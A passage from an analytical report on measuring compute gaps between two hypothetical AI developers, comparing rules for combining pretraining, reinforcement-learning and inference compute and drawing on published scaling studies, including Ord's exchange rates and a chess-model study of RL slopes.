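The middle column hardly changes, while the last rises from 16 until no value is possible. At $\rho = -1$, two thirds of the weight stays at a ratio of 1 however much pretraining compute B uses, so $G$ can never exceed 1.5. Even the mild bottleneck at $\rho = -0.2$ raises the pretraining-only gap from 150 to about 10,000. A gap reported in pretraining units therefore depends heavily on an assumption about substitution that its author may not have stated, while the joint unit is fairly robust to it.

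At the tenfold yearly rate that converted a gap of 150 into 26 months, a gap of 5.3 converts to about 9 months. The rate and the gap have to be in the same unit, so a rate measured for pretraining alone applies to a gap in pretraining units, and a rate for everything scaled together applies to a gap in the joint unit.

### Small gaps and large gaps

The choice of rule barely affects the result when two developers are close together. Performance is some function of the logarithms of pretraining, RL and inference compute. If the function is smooth, it is approximately linear over a small range, so a small change in each logarithm adds a contribution proportional to the local slope. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios, so any smooth rule, including adding, is approximately multiplication with weights near the starting point. The stage weight $a$ is the slope for RL divided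 by the slope for pretraining, and $b$ is the slope for inference divided by the slope for pretraining.

For the CES formula the next correction is also simple:

$$\ln G \approx \sum_i w_i \ln r_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\,V$$

where $V$ is the weighted variance of the logarithms of the ratios. The first term is multiplication. The second contains everything that $\rho$ does at this level of accuracy, and it depends on how uneven the ratios are. Three equal ratios give the same answer under every rule, however large they are. For A and B, $V$ is 0.24, and the approximation gives 6.0 for adding and 4.7 for $\rho = -1$, almost exactly the true values.

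| Stage ratios | Adding | Multiplying | $\rho = -1$ | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 3, 10, 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 3, 1,000, 5 | 336 | 25 | 5.6 | 3 |

The strict bottleneck differs even in the first row because it has a corner wherever two ratios are equal. In the last row, where A has a thousand times more RL compute, the three other rules differ by a factor of 60.

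The formula also has the least support when gaps are large. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the related question of whether a fixed stock of compute would stop AI systems that do AI research from accelerating progress. It notes that economists often estimate $\rho$ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, and it calls extrapolating such estimates over several OOMs "truly heroic". Pretraining has a similar problem. Researchers usually fit scaling laws to models trained on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that a law fitted only to the usual range overestimated the benefit of more text.

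### The cross-term test

Whether two stages are complements or substitutes appears as a cross term, a part of the gain that exists only when both stages grow. For pretraining and RL, the multiplicative rule becomes

$$\log G = \log r_P + a \log r_R + c\,\log r_P \log r_R$$

If $c$ is zero, the leads multiply. If $c$ is positive, A's extra pretraining makes its extra RL more valuable, so the two are complements. If $c$ is negative, they are substitutes. A researcher can estimate $c$ from four systems: B's own, B's with A's pretraining budget, B's with A's RL budget, and B's with both of A's budgets. The researcher converts each result to OOMs of effective compute, then subtracts the two separate gains from the joint gain.

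The CES formula gives a different sign in each case. The table uses only the ratios of 3 and 10, with equal weights, and expresses gaps in the joint unit.

| $\rho$ | Pretraining lead only | RL lead only | Both leads | Product of the separate gaps | Cross term, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 11 | −0.23 |
| near 0 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 | +0.23 |

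Adding the compute from each stage treats the stages as substitutes. A's extra pretraining compute then makes its RL lead a smaller part of the total, so the RL lead contributes less to the overall gap.

The conversion to OOMs is essential, because the same data can show a cross term on one scale and none on another. Benchmark points have this defect, as the easy and hard tests showed earlier, and so does pretraining loss. Roberts and colleagues model loss as a sum of separate terms,

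$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text, $k$ the number of attempts at each problem, and $E$ a floor that no amount of compute removes. $A$, $B$ and $G$ are fitted constants here, not the developers or the gap. They fitted the law to 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

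In this law, extra attempts lower the loss by the same amount however good the model is, so the loss has no cross term, but the equivalent compute does. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.3. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.3 is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.6, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10. Because the same reduction in loss equals a larger compute multiplier when the loss is already low, training and attempts are complements when measured in compute.

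Researchers have found cross terms between pretraining and RL, and between training and inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of RL compute, away from the performance ceiling, and finds that the slope depends on pretraining. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that more training makes performance rise faster with repeated attempts, until that effect levels off. A rule that treats the gain from repeated attempts as fixed therefore undervalues training.

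A single $\rho$ cannot represent every such pattern, because it makes all pairs of stages equally substitutable. Economists avoid this by nesting one CES function inside another. For example, pretraining and RL could combine at $\rho = -1$, and the result could then multiply with inference. With one third of the weight still on each stage, A's lead is 4.6 for pretraining and RL combined, and 4.7 once inference is included. The nested version has two values of $\rho$ to estimate, so it needs more experiments.

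### Estimates of ρ in AI research

Published estimates of $\rho$ in AI mostly concern research labour and compute, and they depend heavily on how the inputs are defined. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.61, between multiplying and adding.

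Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Training runs had grown so quickly that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a strict bottleneck. The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

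The same ambiguity affects A and B. A larger model uses more compute for every token, so ten times the RL compute does not give A ten times as many RL tokens. In the pretraining law that Roberts and colleagues start from, the best model size grows roughly as the square root of pretraining compute, which makes A's model about 1.7 times larger than B's. A then gets 5.8 times as many RL tokens as B and 2.9 times as many inference tokens per query. With the pretraining ratio still at 3, the product of the three ratios is 50 instead of 150, and their geometric average is 3.7 instead of 5.3. Either tokens or FLOPs can be used, as long as the stage weights come from experiments that counted the same thing.

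### The best case for each rule

Adding is right for comparing costs, because developers can move many of their chips between stages, and budgets and legal thresholds apply to the total. As a rule about performance, adding requires the stages to be interchangeable. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this with an example in which a small model that writes out a long chain of reasoning reaches the same correct answer as a much larger model that replies at once. However, every smooth rule allows some trade of this kind. Adding also requires the exchange rate to stay constant however lopsided the mix becomes, so that a developer could skip pretraining and make up for it with enough RL, which no developer of large language models does.

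The case for a bottleneck is strongest when the system physically needs two inputs at once. *Position* (2026) models a data centre's output as the smaller of what its chips can compute and what its power supply can support, since extra chips without electricity produce nothing. RL can come close to this if it lacks tasks, because extra RL compute then has little value. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reported that the number of useful environments, the tasks on which a model practises, was limiting how far companies could scale RL at the time.

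Pretraining has a softer bottleneck between model size and text. With the widely used Chinchilla coefficients, which Sardana and colleagues list, a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter has a loss about 0.25 above the floor. Unlimited text alone would reduce this excess only to 0.08. Growing the model and the text together would take about 1,400 times more compute to reach 0.08, so the limit is far off.

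A strict bottleneck between the stages is harder to defend, because it implies that a developer gains nothing by adding RL and inference compute without more pretraining. But OpenAI's o3 scored well above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss.

Multiplying fits best if each tenfold increase in a stage's compute adds roughly the same gain and no cross term is large. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) adopts a simple version from earlier work, in which doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance the same. This gives both stages a weight of 1. Letting the weights $a$ and $b$ differ is a more cautious version of the same rule.

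Redwood Research also multiplies, combining a 3.5-fold yearly increase in training compute with a 4.5-fold gain from algorithms to get a 16-fold increase in effective compute. Multiplying is safer here than across stages, because an algorithmic gain is by definition a multiplier on compute. But the post calls the single number a useful baseline that misses some nuance, partly because some algorithmic improvements help more as training compute grows.

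For ratios like A's, multiplying with measured stage weights is the best default. In the joint unit, its result is within about 15% of the results from adding and from $\rho = -1$, so errors in the weights are likely to matter more than the choice of rule. The results are no longer close when one ratio is in the hundreds or when the gap is stated in pretraining compute alone, and the cross term then has to come from experiments.

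## What ten times more reinforcement-learning or inference compute is worth

Combining A's leads requires two stage weights, $a$ for RL and $b$ for per-query inference. Outsiders can't measure these directly for the largest models because developers usually keep the relevant curves confidential. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated both from charts that OpenAI had released with its reasoning models. He found that 100 times more pretraining compute has about the same effect as 1,000 times more inference compute or 1,000,000 times more RL compute. The weights depend on two conversions, and the one from RL to inference has reasonable support, while the one from inference to pretraining has less.

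### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two graphs of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One graph plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about two OOMs. The axes originally had no numbers, but OpenAI later released a version with the relative scale marked, which confirms this range.

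A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord reads the RL line as half as steep, so RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. By that reading, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

Taken literally, those percentages imply that RL needs somewhat less extra compute than Ord's round number. If a gain of 33 points over two OOMs continued in a straight line, a gain of 60 points would take 3.6 OOMs, a factor of about 4,300. On the S-shaped curve from earlier, an OOM of inference adds 1.39 to the quantity inside $\sigma$ and an OOM of RL adds 0.69, so the increase needed is about 4 OOMs, or 11,000 times. Ord's number therefore holds up well if the curve is the right shape.

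Ord checks the inference slope against other models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained at nearly the same rate on another AIME test, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that some models level off below 80% on some benchmarks or improve at a different rate, often more slowly.

He also estimates the RL slope from a second OpenAI graph, from the launch of o3, which uses another version of AIME. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL compute, the first three from o1's training and the last from o3's. That is a slope of 0.76 per OOM on the S-shaped curve, slightly steeper than in the o1 graph.

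The other check compares token use. If an OOM of RL compute is worth half an OOM of inference compute (a factor of 3.2), then o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, should match o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. OpenAI's charts show a reduction of about that size. GPT-5 in turn matches o3 with about a third as many tokens on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, and on GPQA Diamond.

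This is better evidence than the slopes because it compares two systems at the same score, which avoids most of the trouble with ceilings. But the GPT-5 comparison isn't an independent test, because Ord doesn't know how much RL went into GPT-5 and observes only that a threefold saving would fit a further tenfold increase. The savings could also come from better training methods. SemiAnalysis, a trade newsletter on chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would rule out better pretraining as the cause. Better RL algorithms, better tasks and deliberate training for brevity could still have contributed. If any of these helped, the extra RL compute alone was worth less than half an OOM of inference.

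### From inference to pretraining

Ord takes the exchange rate between inference and pretraining from two older studies. He reads both as estimating that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training, though neither gives exactly that number.

Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Ten times more training compute made up for using about 15 times less compute during play. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore makes up for about 15 × 15 = 225 times less, well short of the 1,000 that Ord's figure implies. Since 15 is 1.18 OOMs, an OOM of inference is worth 1/1.18 = 0.85 OOMs of training, compared with 0.67 under Ord's figure.

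A larger problem with using Hex is that AlphaZero has no pretraining on human data, and all of its training is a form of RL. Jones therefore measured something closer to an exchange rate between RL and inference. On that reading, an OOM of RL was worth 1.18 OOMs of inference, more than twice what Ord finds for o1. This doesn't refute Ord's RL slope, because a small network learning one game with perfect feedback is weak evidence about how RL works on a language model. But Hex supports a pretraining weight only by analogy.

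The other study, a 2023 survey by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for Epoch AI, covered several techniques for trading training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how large each trade can be. Dividing the training column by the inference column gives a rough inference weight for each technique.

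| Technique | Training compute, OOMs | Inference compute, OOMs | Implied inference weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance between model size and training text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning, which removes parts of a network | about 1 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

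Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that a technique saves about one OOM of either kind of compute by using "somewhat more than 1 OOM" more of the other. Epoch AI simplifies this to one for one, and warns that the trade eventually breaks down. Ord's two thirds is close to the value in the original table for repeated attempts with expensive checking. That row is sensible for A, which uses its fivefold lead in inference compute per query for longer reasoning or more attempts, whereas pruning and the balance of model size and training text change how much compute each token takes. The original table has no estimate for chain of thought, the row that matters most for reasoning models.

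Ord stated the rate more cautiously in Forethought's earlier *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he cited the same two studies for the claim that an OOM of inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. That range includes two thirds, but also Jones's 0.85.

Newer data on reasoning models suggests a weight near or above the upper end of the range. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared how many tokens models grouped by training compute used to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the others. He reports the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 OOMs, which gives a weight of 0.86.

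That weight is per token, and a model trained with more compute is usually larger and so uses more compute per token. If model size again grows as the square root of pretraining compute, the better-trained model uses 3.2 times as much. The weaker model uses 14 times as many tokens, but that is then only 4.6 times as many FLOPs, which raises the inference weight to 1.5. Both values are higher than Ord's, but I would not rely on either, because each point averages the ten best-scoring models in its group and so mixes developers and release dates.

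### The weighted gap between A and B

Ord's equivalence makes 2 OOMs of pretraining equal to 3 OOMs of inference and to 6 OOMs of RL. The weights follow by division:

$$b = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad a = \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Applied to the hypothetical developers, which is an illustration and not Ord's own calculation, they give

$$G_{\text{pre}} = 3 \times 10^{1/3} \times 5^{2/3} \approx 3 \times 2.15 \times 2.92 \approx 19$$

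Weighting reduces the product of the three ratios from 150 to about 19. A's RL lead is the largest ratio, but after weighting it contributes the least, at 0.33 OOMs compared with 0.48 for pretraining and 0.47 for inference. Because the weights sum to 2, the gap in the joint unit is the square root of the weighted product, or about 4.3.

The next table repeats the calculation for other inference weights. Every row except the last uses Ord's finding that an OOM of RL is worth half an OOM of inference, so $a$ changes with $b$.

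| Basis for the inference weight | $a$ | $b$ | Gap in pretraining units | Gap in the joint unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 4.1 |
| Ord | 0.33 | 0.67 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Jones | 0.43 | 0.85 | 31 | 4.5 |
| One OOM for one OOM | 0.50 | 1.00 | 47 | 4.7 |
| No weighting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 150 | 5.3 |

There is a small error in an exponent in Ord's reading of Jones. Correcting it raises the gap in pretraining units from 19 to 31 but changes the gap in the joint unit by only about 5%.

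### Why would RL scale so slowly?

Ord connects the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each unit of RL compute. In pretraining every token gives feedback, while an RL attempt thousands of tokens long may end in a single mark, right or wrong. He estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't explain a slope. If RL compute is 10,000 times less informative at every scale, performance depends on

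$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{10{,}000}\right) = \log_{10} C - 4$$

The curve moves four orders of magnitude to the right and keeps the same slope. It would flatten only if the information per FLOP fell during the run. Ord accepted this and replied that he had meant a looser, qualitative connection between two kinds of inefficiency that both look very large.

Information per FLOP falls as answers get longer. During the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, answer length rose roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$, total compute grows as $n^2$, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope per OOM of compute is therefore half what it would be at constant length. More generally, when length grows as $n^k$, the slope falls by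 a factor of $k+1$.

Ord worked through this calculation in his replies and said it might explain more of the slope than he had first thought. If an OOM of inference were worth a full OOM of pretraining, his data would give RL a weight of one half, and longer answers would account for all of the shortfall. With his own inference weight of two thirds, an OOM of RL is worth a third of an OOM of pretraining, and a factor of 1.5 remains unexplained. He was tentative about this because it rests on a couple of large assumptions.

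Part of the remainder may arise because each grade gives a model less information as its success rate rises above half. A model that solves half its problems gets one bit from each grade, while a model that solves 90% gets about 0.47 bits. But a model also learns less from text as it gets better at predicting it, so it isn't clear that this effect hurts RL more than pretraining.

The commenter's other explanation is that while RL compute was cheap, developers could scale it up faster than they could write good problems, and models overfitted to the problems they had. Once compute becomes the main expense, it will be worth spending more on tasks, and the slope should move towards that of pretraining. This fits Redwood Research's report that a shortage of useful environments was limiting RL in 2025. The commenter guessed that RL would end up 1.5 to 2 times worse than pretraining per OOM instead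 of 3 times, and closer still if developers hold the length of attempts fixed. That would put $a$ between 0.5 and 0.67. With Ord's inference weight, A's lead would be 28 to 41 in pretraining units and 4.6 to 4.9 in the joint unit.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, raises a similar suspicion from the data. Its main objection is that the slopes come from a handful of points on a chart, and that details outsiders can't see often change such trends. It also cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. Those runs used far less compute than o1 or o3. But RL was a small part of OpenAI's training bill at the time, so the company had little reason to make it efficient, and the slope has probably improved since.

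I find this persuasive on the RL weight, which is probably above a third for systems trained in 2026. But it doesn't show that RL beats inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it. It also suspects that he understates the returns to inference, because he mostly leaves out techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one.

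### The price of the next tenfold increase

Given such poor returns, the rapid growth of RL needs explaining, and the answer is that it started from almost nothing. Let $x$ be RL compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. Scaling RL tenfold multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1 + 10x}{1 + x}$$

| RL compute before the increase | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
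|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | × 1.09 |
| 10% of pretraining | × 1.8 |
| Equal to pretraining | × 5.5 |
| 10 times pretraining | × 9.2 |

Ord applies the first row to the step from o1 to o3. If RL raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining, OpenAI used about 9% more training compute and got a model that needed a third as many tokens. That is a very good trade for a company that spends more on serving its models than on training them.

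Scaling up RL adds relatively little to the total cost of training only until RL uses as much compute as pretraining. A chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its developer, xAI, had reached that point. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by roughly a million, because RL is already a large share of it. He illustrates this by imagining that each of the 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 is replaced with five data centres as large as the original, which then train for long enough to use five years of the world's electricity. The result would be one improvement comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

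A and B show the same effect on a small scale. With a weight of one third, ten times more RL is worth 2.15 times more pretraining. B starts with 10 units of pretraining and 1 of RL. It can get that gain by raising its total from 11 units to 20 through RL, or to 22.5 through pretraining, so RL takes slightly less compute. A starts with 30 units of pretraining and 10 of RL. It would have to raise its total from 40 units to 130 through RL, but only to about 75 through pretraining. The exchange rate is the same for both developers, but the better option differs because A already uses more RL, so a tenfold increase adds 90 units for A and only 9 for B.

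### Slopes measured in 2026

Developers have published more about RL scaling since Ord wrote, but mostly about the shape of the curve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", meaning that performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training on many kinds of RL task besides mathematics contests. The lines for RL and pretraining can have different slopes, so his remark is compatible with an RL weight of 1, one third, or anything between.

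Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has the same limitation, because it plots results against RL steps rather than FLOPs. On the model's training problems, pass@1 (the share solved in one attempt) and pass@16 (the share solved at least once in 16 attempts) improve log-linearly with steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rises smoothly. If attempts get longer in proportion to the number of steps, the slope per step can be up to twice the slope per FLOP, by the argument about answer length.

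Answers need not grow steadily during training. Meta penalised long thinking, and on some tests, including AIME, its model first improved by reasoning for longer, then cut its reasoning to far fewer tokens, then lengthened it again as it got better. A developer that controls length this way may avoid some of the factor of two.

The most careful test of extrapolation is on a much smaller scale. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL for 200 steps and fitted two curves to its scores, a straight line in the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute, to test the predictions. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line,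 but one trained on mathematics plus some coding problems began to level off, and the straight line overpredicted its scores by a growing margin. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and noticeably worse for coding and planning.

A doubling is a small step compared with Ord's extrapolation to a millionfold increase, which is about twenty doublings. His o1 and o3 data cover four OOMs, but they combine two training runs and stop well short of six. The claim that 1,000,000 times more RL is equivalent to a full GPT generation therefore deserves very little confidence, and if RL levels off, even that much compute might not be enough. A weight of one third for a ratio of 10, like A's, requires much less extrapolation. But that weight applies only to one pair of systems, because *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that the RL slope gets steeper with more pretraining.

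Ruiloba Portilla finds no consistent change over time in how much models gain per extra inference token. The number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has generally grown, but scores did level off in every release period he studied. If A's fivefold lead in inference takes it past that point, the part of the lead beyond it adds nothing.

No frontier developer has published a 2026 RL curve with compute on the axis alongside an inference curve for comparison, so we can't use the newer models to confirm or refute Ord's estimate that two OOMs of RL compute are worth one of inference compute. His broader forecast has held up less well. He expected one or two more jumps from cheap RL after GPT-5, after which developers could scale only inference compute because pretraining had stalled. Pretraining has since recovered, and the acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated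 is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that developers were losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

The running costs he worried about have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost roughly a third as much, even with its higher price per token. Across tasks, the cost of reaching a fixed capability seems to fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, B could afford the inference compute behind A's present answers within about a year, even if A's fivefold ratio stayed the same.

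## Why the value of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining

Ord's weight of one third for RL rests mainly on o1 and o3, which reportedly share a base model, so that comparison can't show whether the weight would differ for a better base model. If extra RL compute helps a well-pretrained model more than a poorly pretrained one, A's tenfold RL lead helps A's model more than it would help B's, and a single weight is wrong for at least one of them.

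To measure how the value of RL depends on pretraining, researchers have to pretrain many models to different degrees and then train each one with RL, which is far too expensive with models of commercial size. Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues did this with small chess-playing models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

### A small-scale test in chess

Chess is practical for this because a program can check every move exactly, small models can learn to play reasonably well, and the researchers control all the models' training data. Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check), using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

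Training followed the same stages as for a language model. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games people played on the chess website Lichess. The ten model sizes ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and the pretraining data ranged from 200 million to 52 billion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from worked examples to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, they solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the correct solution, and 0 otherwise. To stop the models from remembering puzzle answers from pretraining, the researchers deleted every game that passed through a puzzle position.

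RL started from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, covering four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters. Each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Compute at both stages was measured in FLOP. A pretraining token takes six operations per parameter and an RL token takes ten, because the model must also generate the RL token and a reference copy must process it.

### The RL curve for a single model

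The analysis builds on the S-shaped curves that Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted to single RL runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their law is:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\eta}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share before RL, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $\eta$ sets how steep the curve is.

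Suppose a model solves 10% of problems before RL, the ceiling is 60% and $\eta$ is 1. It solves 15% with a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 35% with $C_{\text{mid}}$, 55% with ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and about 60% with a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases add about 20 points each, and the third adds about 4.

Khatri and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the second half, which worked for stable training recipes. From three repeats of one recipe, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 2 points. Each fit applies to one model and one set of training data, and they left a law that includes pretraining compute to future work. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that the starting model matters a great deal.

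Most of the chess runs were too short to show where the ceiling was, so Shen and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, which is a good approximation away from the curve's two ends. Cheng and colleagues give some mathematical support for this. In their simplified model of RL, a straight line and an S-shaped curve both stay close to the true learning curve over a limited range. A good straight-line fit therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling at higher compute.

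### The joint law

Shen and colleagues combined the two stages in one equation:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $L$ the pretraining loss and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. $R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

The first term, $f$, is the score after a fixed reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, for which they chose 10^20 FLOP. It depends only on the pretraining loss:

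$$f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85\,L}$$

Cutting the loss by 0.01 raises the exponential part by about 14%. Under the pretraining fit, the loss can't fall below about 0.41 however large the model is, so $f$ can't exceed about 68%.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. The absolute rank correlation between them was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 would mean that the models' order by loss exactly matches their order by score. Loss was a weaker predictor of the score just before RL, which is a little surprising because another stage of training gives the models another chance to diverge.

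The second term contains the slope $g$, the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The slope rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), but the best fit used both tokens and model size. In four refits, each leaving out one model size, a tenfold increase in tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. The effect of more data is therefore much better established than that of a larger model.

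The bracket is the number of OOMs by which the RL compute is above or below the reference. At the reference it is zero, so the score is $f$. Choosing another reference changes the RL compute at which $f$ gives the score, but not the slope of each run.

The law predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 1.9 points, or 1.0 when it used the measured loss instead of a predicted one. When the researchers left out all runs of one model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest, the 680-million-parameter model. Applying the law to commercial models means extrapolating to larger sizes, as in the test where it did worst.

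The pattern also holds only where scores have room to rise. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models soon approached the top of the scale, so their slopes were low, the reverse of the pattern on harder puzzles. The main fit therefore uses puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

### From the law to stage ratios

To apply this to two developers, take B as the starting point. Let $s$ be the points that an OOM of pretraining adds at B's level of RL compute, $g_B$ the RL slope on B's base model, and $h$ the amount by which the slope rises with each OOM of pretraining. Over a modest range, A's advantage in points is

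$$R_A - R_B = s\log r_P + g_B \log r_R + h\,\log r_P \log r_R$$

Dividing by $s$ turns points into OOMs of pretraining:

$$\log G = \log r_P + \frac{g_B}{s}\log r_R + \frac{h}{s}\log r_P \log r_R$$

Because $g$ grows with pretraining, $h$ is positive and the last term is the cross term from the four-system test. The two stages are therefore complements, and the same RL ratio is worth more to the developer with the better base model. If $g$ were the same for every base model, $h$ would be zero, the last term would vanish, and the gap would be $r_P \times r_R^{\,g_B/s}$, the product of the two ratios with a fixed stage weight on RL.

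For illustration, let $s$ be 10 points, $g_B$ 4 points and $h$ 1.3 points. The value of $h$ is close to what the chess fit implies, but $s$, $g_B$ and B's score of 9% are assumptions.

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| B | 9.0% |
| B with A's pretraining | 13.8% |
| B with A's RL compute | 13.0% |
| B with both | 18.4% |

A's pretraining and RL leads together give a gain of 9.4 points, compared with 8.8 if their separate gains are added. The two leads are equivalent to 8.7 times more pretraining compute, or 7.5 times without the cross term. Ten times more RL compute is worth 2.5 times more pretraining compute on B's base model and 2.9 times more on A's. The interaction adds only 15% to the gap because A's pretraining lead is small. If A had 100 times B's pretraining compute, the interaction would add about 80%.

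This calculation assumes that pretraining adds the same number of points per OOM at every level, which is doubtful for low-scoring models. Leads that simply multiply look like complements on a hard benchmark, as in the earlier example, so this effect could account for part of the rise in $g$.

The fitted law can be used to check this. In chess, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute shrinks the part of the loss above its floor by a factor of about 1.8, if the developer balances model size and tokens well. The next table combines that rate with the fitted $f$ and the fitted growth of $g$. The starting loss and the first RL slope of 4 points are assumptions, and Shen and colleagues did not make this calculation.

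| Pretraining compute | Loss | Score at reference RL compute | RL slope, points per OOM | Pretraining slope, points per OOM | RL stage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.562 | 13% | 4.0 | 10.6 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 25% | 5.3 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.459 | 39% | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.52 |

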